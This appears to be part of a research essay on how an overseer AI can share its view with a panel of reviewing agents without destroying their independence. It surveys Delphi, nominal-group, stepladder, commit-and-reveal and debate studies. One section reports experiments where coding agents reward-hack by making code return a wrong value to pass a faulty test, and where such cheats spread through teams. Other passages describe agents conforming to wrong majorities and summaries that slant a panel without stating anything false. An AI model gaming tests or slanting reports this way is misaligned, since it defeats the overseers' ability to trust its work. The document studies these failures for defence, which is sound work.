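Dalkey tested Delphi in ten experiments with university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the later experiments in 1999. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) summarises the results. Delphi did better than a plain average of independent estimates in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, and the remaining comparisons were ties or depended on the task.

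The count of twelve studies to two somewhat overstates the evidence for Delphi. Only five of the twelve found a significant improvement over rounds. In the other seven, Delphi was better more often than not, better by an amount that could be due to chance, or better only under some conditions. One of the two unfavourable studies found that Delphi groups were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight questions.

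The results also depend on what the members know. In one study Rowe and Wright describe, panels became more accurate over the rounds when the questions came from their own field and less accurate otherwise. In one of the ties, all the members had the same information, so they had nothing to learn from each other. Five copies of one model with the same instructions and files would be in a similar position. Reviewing agents that each examine a different part of the code have more to learn from each other.

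### Agreement without evidence

Delphi estimates nearly always move closer together, but this may be conformity. Sackman (1974) concluded in *Delphi Assessment* that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended using more rigorous questionnaires instead.

Some experiments support the objection. People who estimated again without any feedback did as well as Delphi groups or better. Most of these experiments gave the Delphi groups only means or medians, so members learned that others disagreed with them but not why.

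Agreement can increase without making the result better. In the code review, the five estimates average 30%. If every agent moves halfway to that average, the spread halves but the average stays at 30%. The average changes depending on which agents move. If the callers agent keeps its 90% and the other four move halfway, the average rises to 36%. If only the callers agent moves, the average falls to 24%.

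Delphi therefore helps when the better-informed members keep their estimates and the others change theirs. Rowe and Wright found this pattern in their own 1996 experiment, where members who were more accurate in the first round changed their estimates less. They also compared giving members no feedback, averages or other members' reasons before the second round. People who read reasons changed their estimates least, but their changes were more often improvements, and their accuracy rose the most. Rowe and Wright recommend sending every member's reasons along with the average, because people with similar estimates may have different reasons for them.

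Statistics can also do harm when they accompany an open discussion. In *Group Decision Support* (Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff, 1991), 24 groups of five professionals and managers discussed a ranking problem by computer. Some groups elected a discussion leader, and some periodically received a table showing each item's average rank and the level of agreement. The table made groups less able to improve on their best member's answer from before the discussion. It raised agreement slightly in groups without a leader, while electing a leader raised agreement more clearly.

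The abstract doesn't report the size of the harm, and 24 groups split across four conditions is a small sample. Still, the result is a warning to developers against showing reviewing agents a running count such as "four of five say safe", which reveals the majority's verdict without giving any reason to hold it.

### Nominal groups

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique around 1970 for groups that can meet. The members first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, and the facilitator lists each without discussion until nobody has any left. The group goes through the list to clarify what each item means. Finally, the members rank the items in private, and the facilitator adds up the rankings.

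The silent writing keeps the ideas independent. The group then sees each item and usually knows who proposed it, so a nominal group is less anonymous than Delphi. Members rank the items privately, but the discussion may already have influenced their votes. The facilitator may call for the next item, ask what an item means and stop a long argument, but leaving out or praising an item would break the procedure.

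The listing round suits a hidden profile, where each deciding fact looks unimportant by itself. In a free discussion, the database agent might never mention that 30,000 customers logged in with the old app last week. If it has to keep adding findings until its list is empty, the fact is more likely to reach the others. Li and colleagues tested a similar step, forced sharing, which made GPT-4.1 far more accurate. They did not add the private ranking, so they tested only part of the technique.

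Experiments with people don't show that nominal groups are generally better than Delphi. Rowe and Wright list six comparisons, of which two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. They suspect that discussion in nominal groups may give too much weight to the most talkative or eloquent members, which would offset the benefit of explaining reasons in person.

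A leader can also do well without either procedure. In a 1979 experiment by Frederick Miner, groups whose leaders had been taught how to direct a discussion were significantly more effective than Delphi groups. But Miner defined effectiveness as the quality of a decision multiplied by how well members accepted it. Acceptance matters much less for five agents that have finished a code review than for people who have to carry out a decision.

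### The stepladder

In the stepladder technique, members join the discussion one at a time. Two people start discussing the problem. When they are ready, a third joins and presents their own ideas before hearing what the first two think. Then all three discuss it. A fourth then joins in the same way. The group may not make a final decision until everyone has joined.

*Extending the Stepladder Technique* (Rogelberg and O'Connor, 1998) compared 26 stepladder groups with 26 conventional groups, each with four students. The students imagined that their plane had crashed in a remote northern area in winter, and ranked 12 items from the wreck by their value for survival. The closer a ranking was to that of three wilderness experts, the higher its score, up to 100.

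| | Stepladder groups | Conventional groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the group's decision | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Average score of the best member's own ranking | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| Groups that beat their best member | 62% | 23% |
| Average distance between the best member's ranking and the group's | 23.0 | 31.6 |
| Total time members spent in the group, in person-minutes | 87.8 | 49.5 |

In an earlier experiment with fixed times for each step, 56% of stepladder groups and 13% of conventional groups beat their best member.

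Students in both the stepladder and conventional groups had ranked the items alone beforehand, so writing an answer first can't explain the difference between the groups. In the conventional groups, the best member had no more influence than anyone else, despite having a better ranking. In the stepladder groups, each newcomer had to tell the others their ideas before having a chance to adjust them.

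The longer discussions may also have helped. Conventional groups that took longer did not do better. Among stepladder groups, time and quality were moderately correlated, but with only 26 groups this could be due to chance.

Members who joined later had about as much influence as the two who started. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, by contrast, the first speaker sways the others before they speak. The stepladder prevents this by keeping newcomers out of the room while earlier members talk.

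An overseer could join the five agents last and state its preliminary view before reading their discussion, so that neither side would influence the other's first opinion. They would then all discuss the change, with the overseer's view disclosed. The experiment provides little evidence about how that last discussion would go, because its participants were students of equal rank.

### Writing an answer before hearing advice

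All these procedures rely on people answering before they hear from others. Psychologists have studied the effect of this on a single person in judge-advisor experiments, in which a "judge" gives an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. A common measure of the adviser's influence is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first answers 40, is advised that the answer is 80 and ends at 52 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. People in these experiments often weight advice at about 0.3, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate on average. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger studied this in 2000 and called it egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

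To test whether writing an answer first protects it from advice, one has to compare people who write first with people who see the advice first. Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick did so in 2015 and found that people who wrote first were more likely to end up near the advice, because people who saw it first tended to push away from it.

An early answer may therefore do little to make the final one more resistant to the overseer's influence, but it more reliably provides a record. If the callers agent writes "not safe, 90%" and later changes to "safe", the overseer can see both answers and ask what changed. If the agent reads the overseer's view first, nobody can recover what it would have answered. The advisers in these experiments had no power over the judge, so agents under an overseer's authority may behave differently.

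### Delphi with language models

A language model makes Delphi much cheaper, because a program can run all the experts and the facilitator. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, give each of five panellists a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The estimate of panellist *j* in round *r* is:

estimate(*j*, *r*) = M(Q, E, persona *j*, F(*r* − 1))

M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence and F the feedback from the previous round. The first round has no feedback, so its estimates are independent except for errors shared by the five copies of the model. A mediator model then reports the spread, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement. It is instructed to stay neutral and recommend no value.

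Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks by hiding one AI agent's success rate and asking for an estimate based on the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average. The results come from a single round with five personas, so they show that the panels' independent estimates were accurate but not whether feedback improves them.

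The panels did go through two rounds when Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts. One study was about how much access to a language model helps someone develop malware. In that study, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the two human panels by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

In a study of ransomware risk, feedback reduced the difference between the estimates of different personas on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5. The estimates of the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Feedback circulated only within each model's panel, so it could not bring the two models together. Even so, close agreement within a panel is weak evidence for its answer, since the other model's panel settled on a different one. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the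 spread in the first round and the disagreement between models.

The personas added little variety. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates of malware risk by only 2 to 3 points on average. An overseer will probably get more varied errors from its agents by using different models, or by giving them different evidence, than by assigning them different personas.

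An earlier system gave the organiser more power. *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used GPT-4o mini as both the experts and the organiser in five rounds about the future of generative AI. The organiser wrote each round's new questions from the average answers to the last one, and a program removed questions that were too similar. Bertolotti and Mari considered the bandwagon effect negligible because the simulated experts did not differ in strength of personality. That seems too optimistic, since the personas in Scalable Delphi had no forceful colleague either and still converged on a summary. An organiser that writes the questions can also steer the panel without stating an answer, by asking more about some possibilities than others.

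Small shifts in estimates can matter when a decision depends on many of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a Delphi panel of language models to estimate probabilities for parts of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to release. For a fragment with seven parts, reaching 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each part. If feedback moved every estimate from 99.3% to 98%, the overall figure would fall to about 87%.

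### How a summary lost the right answer

One question in the ransomware study shows how feedback can remove a correct answer. It asked for the average ransom from a successful attack. The accompanying sheet listed the share of victims who paid (30%) and the average payment among those who paid ($550,000). The human experts took the question to be about victims who paid. In each model's panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

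The fifth persona in the Opus panel read the question as the human experts had and answered $575,000. The mediator then reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and described one expert's estimate as "notably higher". The fifth persona concluded that its estimate was an outlier and lowered it to $275,000. This revision gave the panel's mean a weight of 0.93 by the measure used in judge-advisor experiments.

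Every figure in the summary was accurate, but the summary didn't explain the gap. The mediator could not easily have explained it, because the Opus personas had multiplied the figures only in their private reasoning, and their written explanations mentioned only factors such as modest increases. In the GPT-5.1 panel, one persona had written out the multiplication. The dissenting persona in that panel kept its answer and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

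This evidence covers only one question and two panels, so it can't show how often a summary does such harm. It does suggest asking agents to report the steps that led to their estimates, so that another agent can find the mistake. A lone dissenter learns little beyond the fact that it is alone if the reports give only an estimate and a general justification.

Clarifying the question was a better remedy than adding rounds would have been. Lorenz and Fritz reworded it to say that it concerned victims who paid, and ran the panels again. All ten personas' first estimates were then within 6% of $550,000.

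### Commit and reveal

A sealed view is useful only if nobody can change it after reading the other answers. Commit-and-reveal is a way to guarantee this. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose it for models that grade other models' answers:

1. The judge chooses a score and a secret random string, known as a salt.
2. It publishes a hash of the two, a short code that is easy to calculate from them but practically impossible to reverse.
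3. Only then does it learn whose answer it has graded.
4. It publishes the score and the salt, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that they match.

The salt matters most when there are few possible answers. If an overseer published an unsalted hash of "safe", an agent could learn its view by hashing "safe" and "not safe" and seeing which one matched.

Pardasani and Singh store the hashes on a blockchain so that the public doesn't have to trust the company running the test. A developer who controls the whole code review can get most of the benefit from a log that the overseer can write to once and never edit. The agents can commit their answers in the same way, and the overseer reveals its own only after all five have done so.

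The procedure proves that the overseer has not changed its answer since committing to it, but not that the overseer formed that answer without knowing the others. The program still has to withhold the agents' reports until the overseer has committed. It should also accept only one commitment for each code change, or an overseer could commit to both verdicts and later reveal the one that looks better.

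Pardasani and Singh also ran a pilot with 58 questions to see whether learning an author's identity changes a judge's scores. Some scores moved by several points, mostly on questions about politics or preferences, while scores on factual questions changed little. They tested many pairs of judges and authors on few questions, and their formula for the gap has the opposite sign from their description of the results. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of bias, but the mechanism works whether or not the bias is large.

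### Three places for the overseer's view

An overseer that uses one of these procedures can still reveal its view before the first round by how it words the question. As the ransom question showed, wording alone can send four out of five panellists in the wrong direction. Rowe and Wright recommend balanced questions without emotive words or irrelevant details, and warn that a single number in a question can anchor the answers. "Is this change safe to merge, or not?" is better than "Is there any reason not to merge this?" An overseer that has found a fact, such as the format of the old app's tokens, can add it to the evidence that every agent receives.

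The overseer can submit its estimate anonymously in the first round, as a sixth member of the panel. In the code review, the five agents' average was 30%. The average falls to 27% if the overseer thinks the change is probably fine and writes 10%, and rises to 40% if it has found the problem too and writes 90%. In both cases its estimate has one sixth of the weight, and the agents can't defer to it because of the overseer's role, since they don't know which answer is the overseer's.

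Joining a Delphi panel is a good choice for an overseer that is about as accurate as its agents. A much more accurate overseer would waste its advantage, since Delphi normally weights everyone equally. The agents may also recognize the overseer's answer if its explanation is longer than the others or refers to things that only it can see. If the overseer later makes the decision, it should work from the agents' first-round estimates and exclude its own, to avoid counting its view twice.

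The summary between rounds is the most dangerous place for an overseer's view to appear, because every agent reads the summary and takes it as a description of the panel rather than as anyone's opinion. An overseer that writes it can influence all five agents without appearing to give an opinion.

It does not have to write anything false. Here are two summaries of the same five reports:

- "Four of the five reviewers put the risk at 20% or less. One was notably higher because of a compatibility concern with an older client."
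- "One reviewer ran the old phone app against the new code, which rejected its tokens. The other four put the risk at 20% or less. None of them mentioned testing the app."

The first summary leads with the majority and reduces a failed test to a "concern". The second leads with the test and includes what the majority did not check. An overseer that leans towards "safe" could easily write the first one without intending to mislead. The choice of figure also matters, because a median of 20%, a mean of 30% and a range of 10% to 90% leave very different impressions even though all are correct.

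The simplest protection is to have a separate model write the summary without seeing the overseer's view. A fixed template also helps, for instance one that always lists every estimate and quotes each agent's main finding. With five short reports, the program can skip the summary and pass on all five without names.

A developer can also measure whether the overseer's view leaks through the summariser. The developer gives the summariser the same set of reports twice, once with a note that the overseer leans towards "safe" and once with a note that it leans towards "not safe". Another model then reads each summary and guesses which note went with it. If it guesses right much more than half the time over many code changes, the overseer's view is affecting the summaries.

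The overseer can keep its view sealed until the agents have submitted their final rankings. Its view then has no influence on theirs, and a developer can compare the two records to see how often the overseer overrules the panel and how often it is right to do so. However, the agents can't correct the overseer's mistakes. If it has misread the phone app's code, for example, the callers agent could have quickly pointed out the error, but the panel has already closed. A developer can allow one more round for objections to the overseer's reasons, as long as the program keeps the earlier answers.

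## Stating a view while deliberation is under way

An overseer can also wait for the agents' first answers and then join the discussion. By then the program has saved those answers, and the agents can still correct the overseer if it has misread the code. But their later answers may depend on what the overseer told them. Whether this improves the decision depends partly on what the agents would have gained by talking among themselves.

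### Debate without an overseer

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, modelled multi-agent debate between agents of equal rank. Each agent works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, it draws a ball at random. After each round it adds one ball for every answer it has just read, including its own:

new weight of an answer = old weight + number of agents that just gave it

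probability of giving an answer = its weight ÷ total weight of all answers

Suppose three agents review the login change, and the right answer is "not safe". Each starts with three balls for "not safe" and two for "safe", so its belief in the right answer is 60%. On average, 1.8 of the three first answers are right. Each agent then has, on average, 4.8 of its eight balls for "not safe", which is still 60%.

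The paper proves that an agent's expected belief in the right answer never changes if it satisfies a symmetry condition:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n = pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the agent's own belief, and p₁ to pₙ are the beliefs of all the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. The condition holds if all the agents start with the same belief and read one another. Belief is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Belief can still rise or fall in a single debate. For example, if all three first answers are wrong, each agent's belief falls to 37.5%.

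Voting helps because independent mistakes partly cancel out. In this example, a majority of three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one round of exchange, this falls to 64.2% because agents that have read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistake.

Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern with five copies of a small model on seven tests. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, and a majority vote on five separate answers averaged 76.9%. When all five copies read one another's answers, accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting also beat every form of debate on average. In the worst form of debate for both models, a central agent combined the answers and wrote a new one in every round, and accuracy was lower than with a single copy.

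The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so its neutral result partly follows from that assumption. It also leaves out private facts, which a group has to exchange to solve a hidden profile. Giving the agents different roles sometimes helped as well. On medical questions, agents with personas such as doctor and psychologist reached 84.2% after debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

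### Adding an overseer to the model

The paper's model has no overseer, but adding one takes a single extra term. This extension is untested and is not part of the paper.

Suppose the overseer makes up its mind once and states the same answer in every round. Each agent adds *w* balls for that answer. Let *A* be the number of balls the agent already has, *n* the number of agents' answers it reads, *p* the agents' average belief in the right answer and *q* the probability that the overseer is right. After one round, the agent expects *Ap* + *np* + *wq* right balls out of *A* + *n* + *w*. Subtracting *p* gives:

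expected change in belief = w(q − p) ÷ (A + n + w)

With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8, *A* = 5, *n* = 3 and *w* = 2, belief rises from 0.60 to 0.68 when the overseer is right and falls to 0.48 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.64. If the overseer were right only half the time, the same interruption would lower average belief to 0.58.

The effect grows as the overseer repeats itself.

| Rounds with the overseer's answer | Belief if the overseer is right | Belief if the overseer is wrong | Average belief |
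|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Average accuracy rises because the overseer is right on 80 changes out of 100. Every agent does better on those 80 and worse on the other 20. The agents therefore make fewer mistakes in total, but more of their mistakes fall on the same 20 changes. If the discussion went on long enough, they would all adopt the overseer's answers, so their accuracy would be 80% and they would be wrong on exactly the changes the overseer got wrong.

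This makes their agreement less informative. Before hearing the agents, the overseer has odds of 4:1, or 80%, that it is right. If three agents all give the overseer's answer without having heard its view or one another's, the odds rise to 13.5:1, or 93%. If they agree with it after one round of exchange that included its view, the odds rise only to 8.7:1, or 90%. An overseer that mistakenly treated these three as independent agents with 64% accuracy would put its confidence at 96%.

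In this model, the overseer's first statement has less effect if it comes later. After two rounds without the overseer, each agent has 11 balls instead of five, so two more balls change its belief less. The average gain from the statement falls from 4 percentage points to 2.5. A wrong overseer also does less harm, lowering belief to 0.525 rather than 0.48.

Like the agents in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, these agents treat every repetition as new evidence. The weight real agents give the overseer's view probably depends on how the program describes the overseer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, told three models that a message came from a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The record mattered more than the title in all three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than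 a source with no description. Telling agents how often the overseer has been right could make their trust in it more accurate, if the figure is true.

### Making right answers count for more

In Choi and colleagues' model, debate favors neither right nor wrong answers, because both have equal influence. When the researchers stopped agents from changing a right answer, average accuracy on the seven tests after five rounds was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate. A developer can't do this without knowing the right answers. But an overseer that can run the old phone app against the new code can keep the agents from dropping a correct finding about the app's tokens.

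Confidence is a less reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are right more often and agents give them more weight. If right answers count as 1.2 balls and wrong ones as 0.8 in the example with three agents, expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 63% in the first round, without any overseer.

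Models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained models to state their confidence more accurately and to take other agents' confidence into account. The trained models' debates ranged from 0.1 points less accurate to 6.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, depending on the model and test. An overseer that calls every view "certain" would undo this benefit, because the agents would give its mistakes as much weight as its correct answers.

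Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, instead trained agents to judge arguments better. A model wrote several solutions to a mathematics problem and then read two of them, which usually had different answers. It earned a reward if its next answer was right. Five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 56.7% accuracy by voting on their first answers and 61.6% after one round of debate. With ordinary training, debate lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6%.

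Liu and colleagues describe the benefit by adding a term to the urn model for each agent's private criticism of what it has read. This term has the same form as the overseer's term above, but each agent criticises the arguments separately, while all of them hear the same overseer. Better private criticism can therefore raise average accuracy as much as an overseer's view can, while leaving the agents' errors less correlated. Even this benefit shrinks over time, because the agents read more and more of the same text.

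### What agreement proves after an exchange

Batra and colleagues measured how much independence debate removes. Three copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers. In debate they read one another's responses before each revision, and in a control condition they saw only their own. The researchers calculated how many independent voters the three copies were worth:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

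Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. Three agents count as three voters if they err independently, and as one voter if they are always right or wrong together.

On questions where the agents disagreed at first, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model. Without any exchange, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10, which is still below three because copies of one model share many errors. Five agents with the same correlations after debate would be worth at most 1.09. So if five reviewers all answer "safe" after a long discussion, the overseer should count that as roughly one opinion.

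The measure shows how little extra evidence agreement provides. It doesn't show how accurate the agents are, since agents that all moved to the right answer together would also count as about one voter. After three rounds, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over an initial vote in two models, while the gain in the third was too small to be reliable. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than in the control.

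Debate mostly spread the initial majority's answer. When groups that began split two to one became unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control. The three models were small (8 to 10 billion parameters), and larger ones may stay more independent.

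### Was the agent persuaded?

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion may have found a mistake, given in to the others or simply answered differently the second time. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On the questions where they disagreed, each agent reconsidered its first answer in three separate conditions, in which it saw nothing from the others, only their answers, or their answers and reasoning.

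Agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing anything from the others, so counting every change during a discussion as persuasion would greatly overstate the discussion's effect. Of the answers that stayed the same when agents saw nothing from the others, 29.3% changed to another agent's answer when agents saw only the others' answers. Of those changes, 36% corrected a mistake, 31% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest swapped one wrong answer for another.

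Reading the others' reasoning raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions to 45.9%, from 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. It also used 57% more tokens. An overseer's agents can therefore become more accurate during a discussion without improving its decision.

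A lone agent with the right answer rarely persuaded the others. When Hao and colleagues gave an agent four peers who were all wrong, it answered correctly 5.6% of the time, compared with 14% when one peer was correct and 61% when two were. An overseer that joins as an ordinary peer and only states the right answer may have just as little success. It should say what it has found, or use its authority to order a test.

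An agent's explanation for changing its mind is weak evidence that a good argument persuaded it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' responses, before they had written any reasoning, and forced them to answer. In 49% to 65% of the cases where an agent later changed its answer, it already gave the new one at this point, compared with 13% to 35% in the control condition. Much of the reasoning in a debate therefore comes after the model has settled on an answer, though that answer may still be a sensible response to a good argument.

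In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internals of models that had given in to a wrong majority. They used statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is…", which a model can complete by thinking of Spain, which nobody mentioned, and then Madrid. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted agents all said Rome, and the model answered again. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%.

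The researchers then used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words the model is close to producing. In three of the four models, the unspoken link (Spain, in this example) was often among the top 100 words even after the model had given in. It appeared there more often than an unrelated word, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma and 22 in Qwen3.6-27B. The difference in Llama was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the model's earlier answer.

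Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. A model that reads "Sagrada Familia" may automatically represent Spain, whatever answer it has adopted. Strengthening the signal for the link restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in the others. The result still shows that an agent can adopt the majority's answer and keep the information that led to its original one.

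In one side result, when the researchers hid Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer from it, it gave in 89% of the time, up from 8%. An overseer that joins a discussion should therefore keep each agent's first answer and evidence visible to that agent. The callers agent can then see "the new code rejects the old app's tokens" in its own report when the overseer tells it that the change looks safe.

### Sending work back

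An overseer can also interrupt by rejecting a report and asking for another. Agachan and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with the laptop reports described earlier. The manager, a language model, could return work to any team member up to twice per report, and did so at least once for 32 of the 43 laptops. The team with this manager used 51.5% more tokens.

When the manager returned a draft for revision, the writer mostly kept its text and softened it. The typical second draft preserved 88% of the first, and second drafts averaged about two more hedging words per thousand. Each return was associated with a clarity score 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale, although the manager may have returned drafts that were already weaker. The 11 reports the manager never returned were no worse than those from the team whose manager could only comment, which again suggests that the revisions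 made the reports worse.

Hedging is sometimes right, because a first draft can overstate its claims. Two people also compared the reports for 20 of the laptops and preferred the comment-only team's in 21 of 39 choices, close to an even split. Still, the code review shows why softening could matter. The overseer can act on "The new code rejects the old app's tokens", but "some older clients may experience issues" could describe almost any change.

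Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager return work when a check has failed or a section is missing, not just because the manager thinks the report should be better. They did not test this rule. Under it, the overseer in the code review could return a report that never mentions the callers, but not one that the overseer only finds unconvincing.

### When a verdict approves cheating

When one agent's work is judged, the other agents also learn what will be accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) studied this with agents that solved programming problems. One test for each problem expected a wrong value, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade agents from writing code for particular test inputs and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents cheated by making their code return the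 wrong value for that test.

Most of the 17 experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the live teams, these verdicts came from an automatic check rather than an overseer. The check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so it approved the cheats and rejected the correct solutions. To compare labels, Vaid planted a real cheat in the record and changed only how the record described it. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted, but most still copied it when marked as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

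In one experiment, a second copy of GPT-5.6 Luna read the code and issued the verdicts itself. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Rejecting a bad solution in public may fail because the other agents still see how to pass a test that honest code fails. An overseer could keep rejected work out of the shared record, but nobody has yet tested whether this stops the cheating from spreading.

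Announcing how work will be judged can have a similar effect. When single agents read only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record. An overseer that says "I will approve the change if all the tests pass" gives the agents a reason to stop looking beyond the tests, even though it has not called the change safe. In the code review, no test uses a token in the old format, so every test would pass.

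The effect varies greatly between models. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. Cheating could also carry over to the next task. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Using new agents for each code change should therefore limit the damage from a mistaken verdict.

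### A verdict, a correction or a request

During the discussion of the login change, the overseer could say any of the following.

| Interjection | Example | What the agents receive | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "This is safe to merge." | An answer they can adopt | They all repeat the overseer's mistake |
| Factual correction | "The new code rejects the old app's tokens." | A claim they can check | The claim is false and they don't check it |
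| Request to examine a neglected point | "How many customers still use the old app?" | A question to investigate | The overseer asks about the wrong point |

A verdict is the hardest thing to justify stating at this stage. If the agents adopt it, the overseer learns little from their agreement, and an overseer that makes the final decision can apply its verdict after they finish. A verdict may still be worth stating if the overseer gives its reasons and wants the agents to look for mistakes in them.

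The best evidence on factual corrections comes from the warnings in Vaid's experiments. An honest agent told the others in the team chat that the test was faulty and reminded them of the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet show the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. In another experiment, which had no verdicts, one visible cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two reduced it to 2. A correction should therefore reach the agents before the overseer or an automatic check approves anything.

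Where a correction appears may also matter. When an honest agent explained in the record why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note. The warning in the chat reduced cheating after acceptance, although most agents still cheated. An overseer should send a correction directly to the agents instead of leaving it in a file that they may not open or may read as background.

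These warnings were true, and a false correction could do more harm than an answer given without a reason. In some of Ni and Zou's tests, the scripted agents said that the Sagrada Familia was in Italy before giving Rome as the answer. Gemma then gave in 52% of the time, compared with 25% when the agents gave only the answer. The rate for Qwen3.6-27B rose from 39% to 49%, while Qwen3.5-4B was unaffected. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that a false reason can make a wrong answer more convincing.

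An overseer's reasons can still sway agents when it leaves out its verdict. Batra and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B either a peer's final answer or the peer's reasoning with that answer removed. The answer alone multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's position by about 1.8 on average, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. To keep the agents independent, an overseer should give them the one fact they lack and withhold its longer argument.

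No published experiment appears to have tested asking agents to examine one neglected point during a discussion. The nearest evidence concerns more general requests. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues showed it its own earlier answer and asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they explicitly asked it to reconsider. Asking an agent to reconsider can thus change its answer without giving it new information, perhaps because the request implies that the answer is wrong.

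Brown's work on asking judges to verify an error suggests that asking for a specific fact should be safer. If the overseer asks "How many customers logged in with the old app last week?", the database agent can look up the number and the others can use it. If the number is zero, the agents have good evidence that the concern doesn't matter, whatever they think the overseer suspected.

The overseer can also choose which agents read which answers. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained controller that makes this choice for each agent between rounds. The controller gives no verdict, so this is process direction, although a biased choice could still favour one answer. In the code review, the overseer could send the callers agent's finding about rejected tokens to the database agent and ask whether any of its data is relevant. The database agent would then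 have a reason to mention the 30,000 logins.

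## Speaking last and judging what the agents have said

An overseer that stays silent until the agents have finished can't influence their reports, but it might adopt the majority's verdict without weighing the reasons behind it. It might also read every report and then announce the decision it would have made anyway.

### Weighing, verifying and relaying

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark, RI-Bench (short for "role integrity"), to test how language models judge other agents' work. A model plays a senior official who reads material from subordinates and writes a decision, ruling or report. The researchers prepared the material in advance and changed parts of it while keeping the case the same. They ran eight models through 12,392 episodes in three settings, each testing one duty.

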